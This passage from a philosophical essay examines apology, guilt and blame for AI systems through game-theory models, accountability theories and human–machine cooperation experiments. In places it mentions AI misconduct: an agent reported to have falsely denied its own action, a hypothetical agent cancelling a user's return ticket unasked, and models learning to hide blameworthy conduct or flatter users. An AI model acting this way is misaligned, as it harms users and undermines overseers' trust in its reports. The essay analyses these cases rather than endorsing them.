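| Honest player with a false apologiser | −0.5 | 0.5 |

When γ is 0.5, the cheat saves 1 by refusing to help and gives back only half of that by apologizing. When γ is 1.5, the cheat would have earned more by cooperating. The honest player then gains a little from the apologies, but much less than from an honest partner.

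False apologisers also meet one another, and then neither gains anything. Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues accounted for this by working out which of two strategies would more easily take over a population of the other. To beat cheats who propose commitments, γ must again be greater than c. Cheats who only accept other players' proposals avoid the cost of proposing, so beating them requires γ to be greater than c + 3ε/4, or about 1.19 with the usual values.

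Below the lower limit, false apologisers took over the simulated population because apologising let them keep honest partners in the game. Cooperation fell below the level that revenge had achieved without apologies. Free apologies amount to unconditional forgiveness, which helped only when the benefit of cooperating was at least about three times what the cooperator gave up.

### Why an apology can cost too much

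Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues give the best range as δ > γ > c, so the apology (γ) should also cost less than the compensation for breaking the commitment (δ). Suppose a player who always apologises meets one who never does, and both intend to cooperate but sometimes slip. With δ at 4 and γ at 2, the apologiser pays 2 for a slip and collects 4 if the partner's slip ends the commitment. If γ rises to 5, the apologiser pays more than the partner does for the same mistake.

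Apologisers persisted after γ passed δ. Two apologisers can keep their commitment going for the whole game, and their payments to each other tend to even out. With errors in 10% of moves, apologisers were most common when γ was between 1 and 4, and they remained the most successful players until γ reached about 7. Above that, revenge was again the better strategy.

In another version, players differed in how much they paid when they apologised and how much they required before forgiving. Successful players paid amounts in the same range as before. Players who demanded more than they offered always did badly, because two such players could never forgive each other. The payoffs alone therefore produced something like Darwall's requirement that demands be mutual.

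### Apologies without a commitment

Han and colleagues had earlier compared apologies with and without a commitment behind them. Their players also chose between cooperating and defecting, with b at 2, c at 1, γ at 2 and errors in 5% of moves. When players could make commitments, with compensation of 2.5 for breaking one, the population spent 75% of the time with everyone using the strategy of committing and apologising. Without commitments, the apologising strategy's share fell to 23%. Players who defected and did not apologise had the largest share, 48%, because they could exploit a partner and owed no compensation when the partner broke off.

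For apology alone to hold out against such players, b has to be more than six times c. Cooperation is then so profitable that simpler strategies such as tit-for-tat can also sustain it. The best apology size, γ, was much higher with a commitment than without one, and it rose as cooperation became more valuable.

Both models assume that a player who breaks a commitment will pay the compensation. Han and colleagues see apology as a way to settle a dispute without involving teachers, courts or other outsiders, but in their model apology works well only with a penalty that somebody would have to enforce. Among people, the enforcer might be a court, or friends who would think badly of someone who didn't pay.

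### Guilt that is hard to fake

A cheat is also less of a threat if other players can tell when an apology is false. Rosenstock and O'Connor (2018), in *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, built a model in which they sometimes can. Its players use five strategies:

- *Cooperators* always cooperate.
- *Defectors* always defect.
- *Grim-trigger players* cooperate until their partner defects, then defect for good.
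- *Guilt-prone players* do the same, except that they apologise when they slip and forgive a partner whose apology convinces them.
- *Fakers* always defect and always apologise.

Two players who cooperate earn 2 each, and two who defect earn 1 each. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the other player nothing. An apology costs the person who makes it, but unlike the payment γ, the money doesn't go to the victim. This shows that a cost can deter cheats without compensating anyone. Guilt-prone players always convince their partners, while fakers only sometimes do.

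An apology that requires the same sacrifice from everyone is worth less to a faker. A guilt-prone player can gain many rounds of cooperation from one apology, while a faker gains one more chance to defect and then owes another apology. Rosenstock and O'Connor compare two people who have each stolen a cupcake. The one who hopes to stay on good terms with the baker has more to gain from making the sacrifice than the one who will steal again tomorrow.

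If fake apologies fail even occasionally, apologizers need to give up much less to make faking unprofitable. Suppose that there are no accidents and that games last 20 rounds on average. If fake apologies always work, a faker earns 3 a round where an honest player would earn 2, so faking is unprofitable only if each apology requires giving up more than 1. This matches the condition that γ must be greater than c. If each fake apology works 95% of the time, the faker gets away with it for only about ten rounds before the partner stops cooperating for good. In the other ten, the faker earns 1 a round instead of 2. The gains and losses nearly cancel out, so giving up about 0.03 per apology is enough to make faking unprofitable. *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (2019) makes the general point that apologizers can give up much less if expressions of guilt are even slightly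 trustworthy.

Rosenstock and O'Connor call a strategy stable if a few players using another strategy cannot spread through a population that uses it. The guilt-prone strategy is stable when games last long enough and apologizing lowers a player's payoff enough, with a larger reduction needed when apologies are easier to fake. But constant defection is always stable, so a population could settle on that instead. Rosenstock and O'Connor ran 10,000 simulations for each setting to find out how often this would happen. The simulations started from random mixtures of strategies and left out grim trigger.

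When fake apologies worked 95% of the time, populations were most likely to end up guilt-prone if an apology cost 0.4. When fakes worked 90% of the time, the best cost was 0.2. Both costs are well above 0.03 because a cost that low can keep out only a few fakers, and some simulations began with many. When fakes worked less often, any cost made the guilt-prone strategy less likely to win, because it lowered honest players' payoffs to prove something their partners could mostly see for themselves.

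Rosenstock and O'Connor emphasise that none of this shows guilt is necessary. A "guilt-prone" player is defined by its behaviour, which something other than guilt could also produce. They assume that people feel guilt and ask what advantages could have helped it evolve. Guilt could be useful because it leads people to accept losses and is fairly hard to fake. A trustworthy record of what a player meant to do might also provide a signal that is hard to fake.

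A human apology can also provide evidence missing from these models. According to *Undermining Mental Proof* (2024), a sincere apology shows that the offender understands what the injured person needs and cares enough about the relationship to make an effort. A heartfelt apology for the wrong thing fails, and so does an accurate one that took no effort.

### Guilt in software agents

Some researchers have built a form of guilt into the players. *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals* describes a method that represents guilt as a counter, a threshold and a cost. The counter rises by one each time an agent does something wrong. When it reaches the threshold, the agent can pay the cost to lower it.

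*The evolutionary advantage of guilt* (Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han, 2025) used this method to study how guilt spreads among software agents. Two of its six strategies involve no guilt: one always cooperates and the other always defects. Agents using the other four start by defecting and can then feel guilty, which lowers their payoff by γ. Some respond by cooperating from then on, while others keep defecting. Both types have a "non-social" form, which feels guilty whatever the partner feels, and a "social" form, which feels guilty only if the partner does too. Finding out whether the partner feels guilty lowers a social agent's payoff further.

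This simulation has no accidental defections. Guilt leads agents who began by defecting to stop defecting, whereas in Rosenstock and O'Connor's model it repairs mistakes.

The results depended on who could meet whom:

- **Everyone can meet everyone.** Social guilt spread if checking on the partner was cheap, and it did best when γ was close to c. Non-social guilt died out because constant defectors exploited it.
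- **Each agent deals with four neighbours on a grid.** Social guilt spread under a much wider range of costs. With b at 2, c at 1 and cheap checking, it dominated when γ was anywhere from about 1 to 8. Some non-social guilt survived as well. With b at 4, agents who simply always cooperated often did best.
- **A few agents have many connections and most have few.** With b at 4, there was more cooperation than on the grid, and non-social guilt became common.

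Networks help because agents that feel guilt can form clusters with one another and with cooperators, which gives them some protection from defectors.

Again, γ must be greater than c, the cost of cooperation, for guilty agents who reform to beat those who incur γ and keep defecting. γ and the checking cost together also have an upper limit. In a ten-round game with b = 2 and c = 1, social guilt has the advantage over constant defection only if γ plus eleven times the checking cost is less than 9. If γ is 1, the checking cost must be less than about 0.73.

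Guilt in this simulation carries a real penalty for the agent. Agents cannot fake guilt, and a social agent that checks its partner always gets the right answer. The simulation therefore leaves out faking, which is likely to be a serious problem for AI. In Science News' *Can AI ‘feel’ guilt?*, Rosenstock, who did not work on the simulation, says that a single study of this kind cannot support strong conclusions. She also asks what would count as a verifiable penalty for an AI system, since a chatbot can say sorry while giving up almost nothing.

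Han and Pereira worked on most of these models, so the models' agreement on the lower limit is weaker evidence than it would be if separate groups had built them. Rosenstock and O'Connor worked separately and made different assumptions, so their model gives some independent support.

Developers can also impose guilt without waiting for it to spread. In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, Mehta and Shah (2026) trained pairs of agents by trial and error and reduced an agent's reward when its risky choice left its partner badly off. Agents with a penalty based on human data chose the safe option in 46% of rounds, compared with 10% for agents with no penalty and 48% for people in a similar task. The penalty evidently changed what the agents learned, but there is little reason to think it captured the strength of human guilt, because the estimate from the human data was not statistically significant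 (p = 0.44).

### What the models imply for premise 2

The models support the second half of premise 2, about having something to lose. Apology works when it requires the offender to give something up or is hard to fake, when partners remember how they have treated each other, and when they are likely to meet again. A player unaffected by any payment could defect and apologise indefinitely, as if γ were zero.

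In these models, though, a loss matters only because other players are less likely to copy a strategy that earns less. An AI system that felt nothing could still lose in this sense if its failures led developers to retrain it or users to abandon it. Lenaerts and colleagues suggest that an agent's penalty could be a fall in its user's regard for it, but admit they don't know what penalty would suit an autonomous agent. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) found in *From Apology to Action* that apology, compensation and later cooperation don't always occur together in language-model agents, so an agent's words alone may be a poor guide to its behaviour.

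The models give less support to the first half of the premise, about capacities. A player has to notice a defection, remember it and respond to an apology, but doesn't need guilt or any moral understanding. A defender of the accountability argument can reply that these players do not hold one another accountable, because they never ask for reasons or recognise that anyone has a right to complain. Their blame consists of ending the agreement and collecting the compensation, which Darwall would regard as a threat. The models show that threats and payments can sustain cooperation, but not that people rely on them alone.

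Apology is useful to these players because they can't see one another's strategies. A player who defects may be a cheat or a cooperator who slipped, and a costly apology helps a partner tell which. If developers could establish by testing that an AI system would not exploit people, its users could treat a failure as a fault to fix and would not need an apology to reassure them. This would give people another basis for cooperating with AI systems, though it depends on tests that the system could not fool.

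Lenaerts and colleagues acknowledge that their model ignores intentions, emotions and the effect of repeated offences. In all of these models, the players are also equals, with the same choices and the same amounts to gain or lose. A company can retrain an AI system or switch it off, but the system has no such power over the company. A person who depends on an AI assistant for work may be unable to stop using it when it fails them, so they can't credibly threaten to stop cooperating. Demanding more than one would offer fails between equals, but it might work for a stronger party.

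Copying causes a different problem, because the players in these models keep track of individual partners and make mistakes independently. A developer can run thousands of copies of the same AI system, and a flaw in one is likely to be in all of them. A user who gives up on one copy may deal the next day with another that has the same flaw and no record of the offence. Even if the first copy had given something up to apologise, the user would have little reason to trust the second unless the developer had corrected both.

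## Whether an AI system can be a fair target of blame

A user who gives up on an AI system after it fails may not be blaming it, just as someone who throws out a leaking kettle isn't blaming the kettle. Blaming the system means treating it as having done wrong. According to premise 3, AI systems lack the capacities that mutual accountability requires and have nothing to lose, which implies that blaming them would be a mistake.

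In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) separate whether a target deserves blame from whether blaming it would do any good, two issues that the dispute tends to mix. A parent can do some good by scolding a toddler who does not yet deserve blame, and a dying man may deserve blame for an old betrayal even if blaming him would achieve nothing. Writers who oppose blaming AI mostly argue about what the systems are, while writers who favour it often argue about what blame would achieve, so both sides could be right.

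### What blame requires of its target

A target of blame must be an agent of some kind. Altehenger and Menges use a minimal definition from the philosopher Christian List, on which an agent has states that represent how things are, states that set its goals, and the ability to act on both. They assume that many AI systems already meet this standard. Toddlers, psychopaths and many animals meet it too, so the definition alone doesn't determine who is open to blame. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, use an even lower standard and see little reason to deny some agency to a sponge larva that swims towards the light, or to a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room. In their account, only more sophisticated agents reflect on themselves, understand other minds and govern themselves by norms.

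Someone who blames Sam for the missed flight assumes that he can grasp reasons. Current language models do well here. Given the story, a model can explain what Sam owed Ruth and why a late night is a poor excuse. It is less clear that the reasons a model gives for its own conduct are the ones that produced it. *Asymmetric Communication* cites experiments by Lindsey, who planted the representation of a known concept in a model's internal activity and measured how this affected the model's reports about itself. The models showed a limited and very unreliable awareness of their own states.

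OpenAI reported in October 2026 that one of its agents had falsely denied something it had done. A person who lies about their conduct is still answerable, because they are evading a question they understood. If a model only produced a plausible denial, without any grasp of why it was asked, it was not evading the question, though its denial could look the same as a lie from outside.

Blame also assumes that its target can recognise a demand as legitimate, which Darwall thinks takes more than giving in to pressure. Developers train agents to follow their users' instructions, to refuse some of them, and to ignore commands hidden in web pages by strangers. An agent that does this reliably sorts demands by who makes them and what they are for. But it might do so because training rewarded it, without recognising that anyone had a right to ask, much as a well-drilled army recruit might obey an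 order without recognising the officer's right to give it.

When blame makes people feel guilty, the guilt hurts and changes what they do next. Altehenger and Menges think current AI systems plausibly have no conscious experience, in which case blame cannot hurt them. It is easier for blame to change what a system does next, and they describe two ways this could happen. A system could detect that people are blaming it and alert a human supervisor, who would decide whether the complaints were justified and adjust its priorities. Or developers could train it on many examples of blame so that it learns from new ones by itself. They add that a well-built system would not blame its critics in return, as people do, or fail to act on a lesson through weakness of will.

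Teaching an AI system to avoid blame is probably less promising than its proponents think. The system may learn to hide what people would blame it for, or to please angry users who are in the wrong. Children learn to do both. A human supervisor would catch some of this, but then the supervisor, rather than the system, would judge which demands are warranted.

In the game models in the previous section, apology worked best when the offender had something to lose. Shea (2026), in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, argues that AI agents currently act for purposes that others have imposed on them, whereas living things have purposes of their own. Chai and Railton describe the same division of labour, in which a passenger tells a driverless car where to go or an engineer gives a coding agent its task, and the AI then chooses smaller goals and a plan. If the car gets lost, the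 passenger misses the appointment. Shea allows that non-living things could have purposes of their own, and sees "tiny hints" that AI systems could develop in that direction.

Being retrained or abandoned would still count as a loss for an AI system in the sense that mattered in the game models. Whether AI systems have anything to lose therefore depends on whether a loss has to matter to the system to count as one.

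The last requirement is a lasting identity, since it makes little sense to blame someone for what somebody else did. *The Embodied Hijack* (Macrine, 2026) lists continuity over time, vulnerability, and the need to keep themselves alive among the properties that current conversational systems lack. Many chat systems begin each conversation with no memory of earlier ones, although developers can give an agent stored notes to carry forward.

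Premise 3 is weakest on the grasp of reasons and strongest on stakes and identity. Its case on recognising demands rests on a doubt about what underlies the system's behaviour, which better behaviour alone will not remove.

### Tollon's case for the objective attitude

Tollon, who exempts AI from all three senses of responsibility, starts by asking when anger is fitting, meaning there is the right kind of reason to feel it. If a phone freezes just as its owner is about to buy discounted running shoes, the owner is understandably annoyed because it blocked something they wanted. Anger at a person also carries a complaint and an urge to retaliate. Tollon thinks it would be absurd to feel this kind of anger towards a phone, and argues that current AI is no better a target.

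The argument takes the three senses in turn:

- **Attributability.** A machine does not care about anything. Any values it appears to stand for come from the people who designed and deployed it, so it has no character for anyone to admire or despise.
- **Answerability.** A system can provide an explanation of its output but not a justification. A streaming service might reveal that it recommended a programme because of the viewer's history or a sponsorship deal. Whether it was right to do so depends on standards outside the system, and people have to apply them.
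- **Accountability.** To treat someone with too little regard, an agent must be able to weigh other people's interests. It must also be able to take up the point of view of the person it has harmed, and no current AI system can.

Tollon concludes that the objective attitude is the fitting one, so people should manage AI systems rather than resent them. People may still resent them, since learning that an emotion is unfitting does not always make it go away.

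Tollon's argument about answerability is the part that has held up least well since 2022. When asked to defend a recommendation, a current language model will appeal to standards as well as causes, and may withdraw the recommendation if the user gives a better argument. An AI agent arranging a meeting can weigh one person's childcare against another's long journey. Tollon could reply that these are more outputs for people to assess, and that the system has made no judgement of its own. But that reply needs an account of what a judgement is, because machines as well as people can now produce and revise reasons.

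Tracing a machine's values to its designers also does not settle whether it is exempt from blame. JoJo, the dictator's son, got his values from his father, and philosophers disagree about whether that exempts him. Nobody thinks that being brought up by someone is enough for an exemption. To distinguish a machine from JoJo, who cares a good deal about being like his father, Tollon must also claim that a machine does not care about anything. Shea's distinction between imposed purposes and an agent's own would support that claim, at least for now.

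*Artificial Moral Responsibility* (Tigard, 2021) starts from Shoemaker's division of responsibility into several kinds, as Tollon does, but is more open to holding machines responsible. A machine might have something like character, judgement or regard for others without having all three, and it could then be responsible in one sense and exempt in the others. Tigard concedes that this partial responsibility will fall short of the responsibility people have for what they do. It is also possible only if there really are several kinds of responsibility, which Smith denies.

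### Utterances without commitments

*Asymmetric Communication* gives a reason for exempting language models that does not depend on how capable they are. It draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting something means taking on a commitment. If Ruth says that the airport train runs all night, Sam may ask how she knows, hold her to what follows from it, and trust her less if it turns out to be false. In what Brandom calls scorekeeping, each speaker keeps track of what the others have committed themselves to and whether they were entitled to it.

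On this view, the user is the only scorekeeper in a conversation with a language model. The user decides whether the output is correct, and the output counts for something only if the user accepts it. If a lawyer files a brief containing a case that a model invented, the lawyer has to answer to the judge. The model's output was wrong, but the model had made no commitment that it could break. The paper holds that the same would be true of a far more capable system, though its fluency would make this easier to forget.

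No test of a model's behaviour could refute this claim, because the paper's criterion is the speaker's position in a practice. A speaker can undertake a commitment only if others in the practice can challenge and sanction the speaker, and the speaker must bear the consequences. The paper leaves open whether future institutions could put an AI system in that position.

The argument fits chatbots better than agents. An agent that deletes a photographer's archive has done damage whether or not anyone treats its output as a move in a conversation. People may still be the only ones who answer for the damage, but a theory of assertion can't establish that without a further argument about action.

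If standing depends on practice, it can change when the practice does. Law and custom came to treat companies as parties that can make and break promises, and some writers think of personhood itself as a set of obligations that communities can assign. If people began to hold AI agents to their word and penalise them for breaking it, *Asymmetric Communication* could call this a mistake only by pointing to something the agents still lacked. The obvious candidates are the capacities already discussed, such as a stake in the outcome. The argument therefore supports premise 3 as a description of the present, but it cannot show that AI systems will always be outside the practice.

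### What blaming a machine could achieve

Altehenger and Menges argue that there is a pro tanto reason to blame AI systems, meaning a reason that others may outweigh, if blaming them would do enough of the good that blame does among people. They base this argument on what blame is for and set aside what AI systems deserve.

They don't think blaming an AI system can provide the payback that some people want, because payback has to harm its target, and blame doesn't cause an AI system pain or obviously frustrate anything it wants. They also doubt there is anything good about making the guilty suffer. The other benefits of blame look more promising.

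Their main example is a self-driving car that puts its passengers' speed ahead of pedestrians' safety. Even if the car cannot discuss this, its critics can discuss with one another why it was wrong, as people today discuss the crimes of long-dead slaveholders. A pedestrian's protest has a point even if the car never registers it, because protesting makes it clear that pedestrians' safety matters. Blame can also show solidarity. If a robot waiter served white customers first, an onlooker who objected would be siding with the other customers.

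Finally, blame helps people manage relationships. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that to blame someone is to see that they have damaged a relationship and to adjust one's attitude accordingly. Altehenger and Menges imagine a butler who draws up the staff rota carelessly and an employer who then gives the job to another servant. They think a household that stopped relying on an AI system for the same reason would be doing something very similar.

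Scanlon's account distinguishes blaming an AI system from blaming a kettle for leaking, though the two sound alike. On his account, a party to a relationship must be able to make decisions and to meet the relationship's standards regularly and not by accident. A kettle makes no decisions, but an AI system that starts searching for bargains when it should be drawing up the rota has, in a thin sense, made a bad decision.

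A much harsher view is that blaming robots is both irrational and morally wrong. It is irrational, on this view, because a robot does not meet the conditions that make resentment, forgiveness or punishment reasonable. Altehenger and Menges answer the charge of wrongdoing by arguing that undeserved blame is normally unfair because it hurts someone who doesn't deserve it, and they think blame cannot hurt an AI system.

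This answer would fail if AI systems turned out to be able to suffer, because blaming them unfairly could then wrong them. But having something to lose would also make them more like the people blame is meant for.

Blaming the machine may also be wrong because it may let the machine's makers escape blame. Altehenger and Menges accept this, and say that it will sometimes be better to blame only the company. They also expect cases in which nobody else is at fault, and others in which the real culprit is absent and a victim needs support at once. However, someone could usually give that support by saying that what happened was unacceptable, without directing anger at the machine.

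The benefits of blame that best carry over to AI systems are those that need nothing from the target. Protest against a dead dictator or a car works because it is addressed to everyone else. Altehenger and Menges may well be right that people have some reason to blame AI systems, but this hardly affects premise 3, which concerns whether a system can reply. They recognise that the fullest kind of conversation would need a system that understands a challenge, learns from it and asks for forgiveness.

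In *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, Gogoshin (2024) assumes that AI systems cannot deserve blame, so that no one will be answerable for some harms, but denies that this threatens anything worth protecting. Theorists credit blame with teaching people to behave well, sharpening their sense of moral reasons, holding wrongdoers to account, and settling what people owe one another. Gogoshin thinks these benefits serve two main aims, which are to get people to act responsibly, which reduces harm, and to get them to take responsibility. Blame also causes harm, and Gogoshin thinks there are better ways to pursue both aims.

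If Gogoshin is right, an AI system's inability to take part in blame is a less serious defect than the accountability argument suggests. A defender of the argument could reply that the alternatives to blame are unproven, whereas people have blamed one another throughout known history.

### Comparing AI systems with companies

Companies have no feelings, but people blame them and courts fine them. List argues that AI systems could be responsible in much the same way. *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* (Gogoshin, 2021) summarises his view that a responsible agent must be able to make moral judgements about its options and act on them, to get the information those judgements need, and to control which option it takes. A company can meet the first condition by setting up an ethics committee or compliance department. List sees no reason in principle why an engineered system could not meet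 all three, though he accepts that some may not yet.

List also proposes giving an AI system something to lose by backing it with assets, guarantees or insurance. The system or its legal representatives would pay fines and compensate anyone it harmed. This would help victims, but the penalty would probably influence whoever put up the money more than the system. A developer could even use a small fund to limit its own liability.

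The main objection to comparing AI systems with companies is that companies have people inside them. When a ferry company has to answer for a fatal accident, its managers can understand the complaint, feel ashamed and lose their jobs. An AI system with an insurance policy is more like a company with no staff. Altehenger and Menges reply that human members cannot be essential, because people also adjust their relationships with pets. For example, an owner may be less willing to play with a dog that bites.

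The example of pets shows that people can adjust a relationship with something that contains no people, but not that a dog can be accountable. Few owners expect their dog to understand that the owner had a right to complain. Companies seem to be accountable in a fuller sense because some of their members can understand when others have a right to complain. Tigard notes that people fine corporations even though a corporation is unlikely to respond in the right way. But fines work by changing what managers do, and an AI system would need some other part to fill the managers' role. List's proposal partly solves the problem of sanctions but makes no progress on the problem of understanding.

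### Children, psychopaths and people who just follow the rules

Gogoshin argued in 2021 that the usual standard for responsibility is higher than the one people apply to each other in practice. Suppose a man has promised to help a friend move house but stays at a sports bar to watch the end of a match. The friend's resentment stings, and next time the man turns up. In Gogoshin's view, he already had a moral reason to keep his promise, and the resentment gave him another, the wish to avoid being resented again. Since people cannot observe each other's motives, blame mainly shapes behaviour, and people who respond to it in the right way count as responsible whatever their motives.

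Gogoshin concludes that, by that standard, a robot that could reliably follow a community's moral rules would also be responsible. A stricter standard would exclude many people who behave well mainly to avoid disapproval. Gogoshin accepts that following rules reliably falls short of full moral independence, and does not claim that such a robot would have a person's rights.

Darwall would object that people look for more than compliance. If the man turned up but said he had come only to avoid a scene, the friend would get the help but still feel let down. People often cannot tell someone's motives, but they care about them and revise their blame when they find out. But many working relationships continue with good behaviour alone, and Gogoshin's account describes them quite well.

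Blame can be useful before it is deserved, as with small children. Tollon says that parents punish children to help them develop, whether or not the children deserve it. Altehenger and Menges agree that it may be right to blame a child who is not fully blameworthy, but deny that this makes the blame fully appropriate.

Blame would help form an AI system that learned from complaints, as it helps form a child. But a developer usually decides which complaints to train on and what the system should learn from them. A child who has been scolded can ask why, sulk, or decide that the parent was unfair, and Strawson's "rehearsals" lead to real participation partly because the child responds in these ways. Scolding children also makes sense because they normally grow into people who can answer for their actions. Nobody knows whether training an AI system on complaints would make it able to do the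 same.

Psychopaths may understand what others expect of them, and be able to say so, without seeing why it matters that they have hurt someone. Shoemaker therefore exempts them from accountability. He thinks they remain responsible in the other two senses, because people can still despise their character and ask them for reasons. If he is right, an AI system's ability to talk fluently about morality does not show that it is accountable.

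Comparing AI systems to psychopaths can mislead, because the word "psychopath" suggests cruelty. A model trained to be considerate might treat people well while feeling no more for them than a psychopath does. Strawson's reactive attitudes are responses to good or ill will, and such a system might have neither.

### Tomasello on artificial and natural agents

In *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents*, Tomasello (2025) suggests that researchers who want more human-like AI could learn from the series of agents from which humans evolved. Each kind controlled its own behaviour in a more complex way than the one before. Humans then began to form shared agents, which they coordinate through language.

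*Agency and Intentionality* (2025) describes an agent as a feedback control system that pursues a goal, chooses how to act and checks whether the action is working. A thermostat also works by feedback, but an agent makes informed decisions about what to do. According to *Evolutionary foundations of social identity*, an ape monitors and corrects its own behaviour, while human partners who share a goal also monitor and correct each other's.

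A coding agent that runs tests and fixes its own mistakes regulates itself as the ape does. When a user complains and the agent changes course, the feedback may run in only one direction. For the pair to form a shared agent in Tomasello's sense, the AI system would also have to hold the user to their common goal, and each would have to accept the other's corrections as coming from both of them. Lange and colleagues propose an assistant that objects when its user cuts corners, which would provide feedback in the other direction. Establishing whether it would see the partnership as a "we" is as hard as establishing whether it recognises a demand.

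Tomasello is interested here in making AI more human-like, which is a different goal from making it safe. His history also suggests that language came late, in creatures that already had goals and controlled their own behaviour. Language models, by contrast, acquired language through training on human text.

Macrine thinks this difference explains why people so readily treat language models as though someone were there. For most of human history, only living, vulnerable beings with a past and a future could hold a fluent conversation, so fluency was good evidence of such a being. Macrine predicts that people will keep responding this way even when they know a system has no mind. If Macrine is right, experiments on how people treat machines are weak evidence about whether machines are responsible, even on Watson's reading of Strawson, because people react to signs of a mind even when there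 is no mind.

### What exactly is to blame

Suppose Ruth asks an AI agent to book her a new outbound flight, and it also cancels her return ticket without asking her. The next morning she opens a new conversation and complains. The copy that replies runs on the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) but has no memory of the booking. It reads the log, says cancelling the ticket was wrong and explains why.

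Ruth has received an answer, but it may not have come from whatever wronged her. *Tools, Agents, and Sycophantic Things*, a blog post about describing language models as if they had beliefs and desires, raises a similar question about what such descriptions refer to. Its author had assumed they refer to a single chat with a model, but other people apply them to the model as a predictor or a simulator, or to an instance or a thread. Ruth might therefore blame at least four different things.

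| Target | Connection with the cancelled ticket | What acting against it would do |
|---|---|---|
| The first conversation | The decision took place there | Closing it would leave every other conversation unchanged |
| The trained weights | They made the decision possible and perhaps likely | Retraining them would change copies that had done nothing wrong |
| The persona, the named character that the system presents | Carelessness may be part of the character | The developer could rewrite the character, or keep it and replace the weights |
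| The developer | It built, tested and released the system | Fines or lost customers would give it a reason to improve the system |

The three senses of responsibility apply to different rows of the table. If the cancellation expressed a careless disposition, that disposition probably belongs to the weights and the persona, so the second copy shares it. But a model can respond differently to the same request, so another copy might not have cancelled the ticket.

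If blame depends on answerability, its target is in the first conversation, where the agent did whatever reasoning it did. The second copy can reconstruct the reasons from the log, and being built the same way may help it guess well. But it can't answer for the first copy, just as an identical twin of Sam's could explain why Sam overslept but couldn't answer for him.

To be held accountable, something must last long enough to bear a loss. The first conversation is over, but the developer still exists and can refund the ticket, so Ruth has a practical reason to complain to the developer.

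One person can sometimes answer for another. An airline employee who has never met Ruth can apologise for a cancelled flight, because the airline has authorised employees to do this and will honour what they promise. The second copy could answer for the first in the same way if the developer authorised it to apologise and honoured its promises. It would then speak as the developer's representative, and the developer would take responsibility. Ruth might not mind, but the arrangement would not make the AI system itself accountable.

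The developer may not be at fault either. It may have tested the system carefully and had no way to foresee this mistake, or Ruth may have given the agent confusing instructions. The developer could still choose to take responsibility. Gogoshin describes the philosopher Elinor Mason's proposal that people can take responsibility for things they did not fully control, such as the effects of their own biases. Mason limits this to a person's own actions, so a developer that took responsibility for its agent's actions would go beyond her proposal.

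Engineers could try to give an agent a more lasting identity, perhaps with a permanent memory, a public record of its conduct and a fund to pay for the damage it caused. Ruth could then complain to the agent that cancelled her ticket, and it would have a record of doing so. But a developer could still restore the agent to its state before the mistake, or make two copies of it afterwards. Both copies would remember cancelling the ticket and have an equal claim to be the agent that did it. A penalty for one would not affect the other unless the developer tracked every copy and applied the penalty to them all.

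## How people and AI systems respond to each other's wrongs

Ruth may not know exactly what to blame for her cancelled return ticket, but she will probably react anyway. People already have to decide how to treat AI systems, whatever those systems deserve, and developers have to decide how the systems should treat people and one another.

### Taking advantage of a cooperative machine

Researchers have mostly studied how people treat machines by having people play games with them for small sums of money. In the Trust game, the first player can either end the game, giving both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player can then give both players 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing.

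*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) used this game and several others to test why people cooperate less with machines. People might expect machines to be selfish, or they might exploit machines that they expect to cooperate. The results supported the second explanation. Among second players, 75% chose the equal split when a human first player had trusted them, but only 34% did when the first player was an AI agent, although they had expected the AI agent to cooperate about as often as a human. In Stag Hunt, where betraying a cooperative partner loses a player points, people treated humans and AI agents much alike, so they seem to have cared more about the money than about beating the machine.

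Those experiments took place before ChatGPT, and the "AI agent" simply cooperated as often as people had in the same game. The results also don't hold everywhere. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) gave 600 people in Japan translated versions of two of the games and compared them with 604 people from the earlier American experiments. The table shows how many cooperated.

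| | With a human | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second player, United States | 75% | 34% |
| Trust game, second player, Japan | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, United States | 49% | 36% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, Japan | 41% | 42% |

The experiment by Karpus and colleagues was too small to establish their claim that people in Japan do not exploit AI agents. Among Japanese participants who knew or expected that their partner would cooperate, 61% cooperated with an AI agent and 69% with a human. The experiment had only a 23% chance of detecting a gap of that size. There is better evidence that exploitation is weaker in Japan than in the United States, though it comes mainly from the Trust game.

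The two groups also reported different levels of guilt. On a scale from 0 to 6, average guilt was 1.5 among Americans who had exploited a human, 0.7 among Americans who had exploited an AI agent, and 2.5 among Japanese participants who had exploited an AI agent. Guilt may have restrained the Japanese participants, but the experiment shows only that guilt and restraint occurred together. The Japanese participants may also have been thinking of a person who stood to lose money.

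Nobody received the AI agent's winnings. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) tested how much this matters with 1,198 people. Participants reciprocated much more when they knew a human would receive the machine's payoff than when they knew no human would. Outside the laboratory, a person or company usually does gain or lose money. For example, a customer who lies to a shop's refund chatbot is taking the shop's money. Games in which nobody receives the machine's payoff may therefore exaggerate how badly people would behave.

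### Breaking promises to language models

The AI agents in those games could not talk. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,152 people played a prisoner's dilemma, some of them with language-model agents. Before each of ten rounds, participants exchanged messages with a new partner, knowing whether it was a human or a machine. The researchers instructed some agents to help their partner, others to maximise their own winnings, and a third group, the "fair" agents, to balance their own winnings against the joint result, with a slight preference for their own.

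People cooperated with the fair agents about as often as with other people, and less often with the other two kinds of agent. The helpful agents kept their promises and still got less cooperation than the fair agents, which sometimes broke theirs. In the game models, too, other players exploited unconditional cooperators. Participants' beliefs about one another may explain part of the result. Those who played with fair agents thought most other participants were cooperating, while those who played with helpful agents were divided on this. These beliefs predicted people's own choices better than anything else the researchers measured.

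The three kinds of agent also differed in what they wrote and how they reasoned. Any of these differences could have affected the results, so it doesn't follow that an agent should break a promise now and then.

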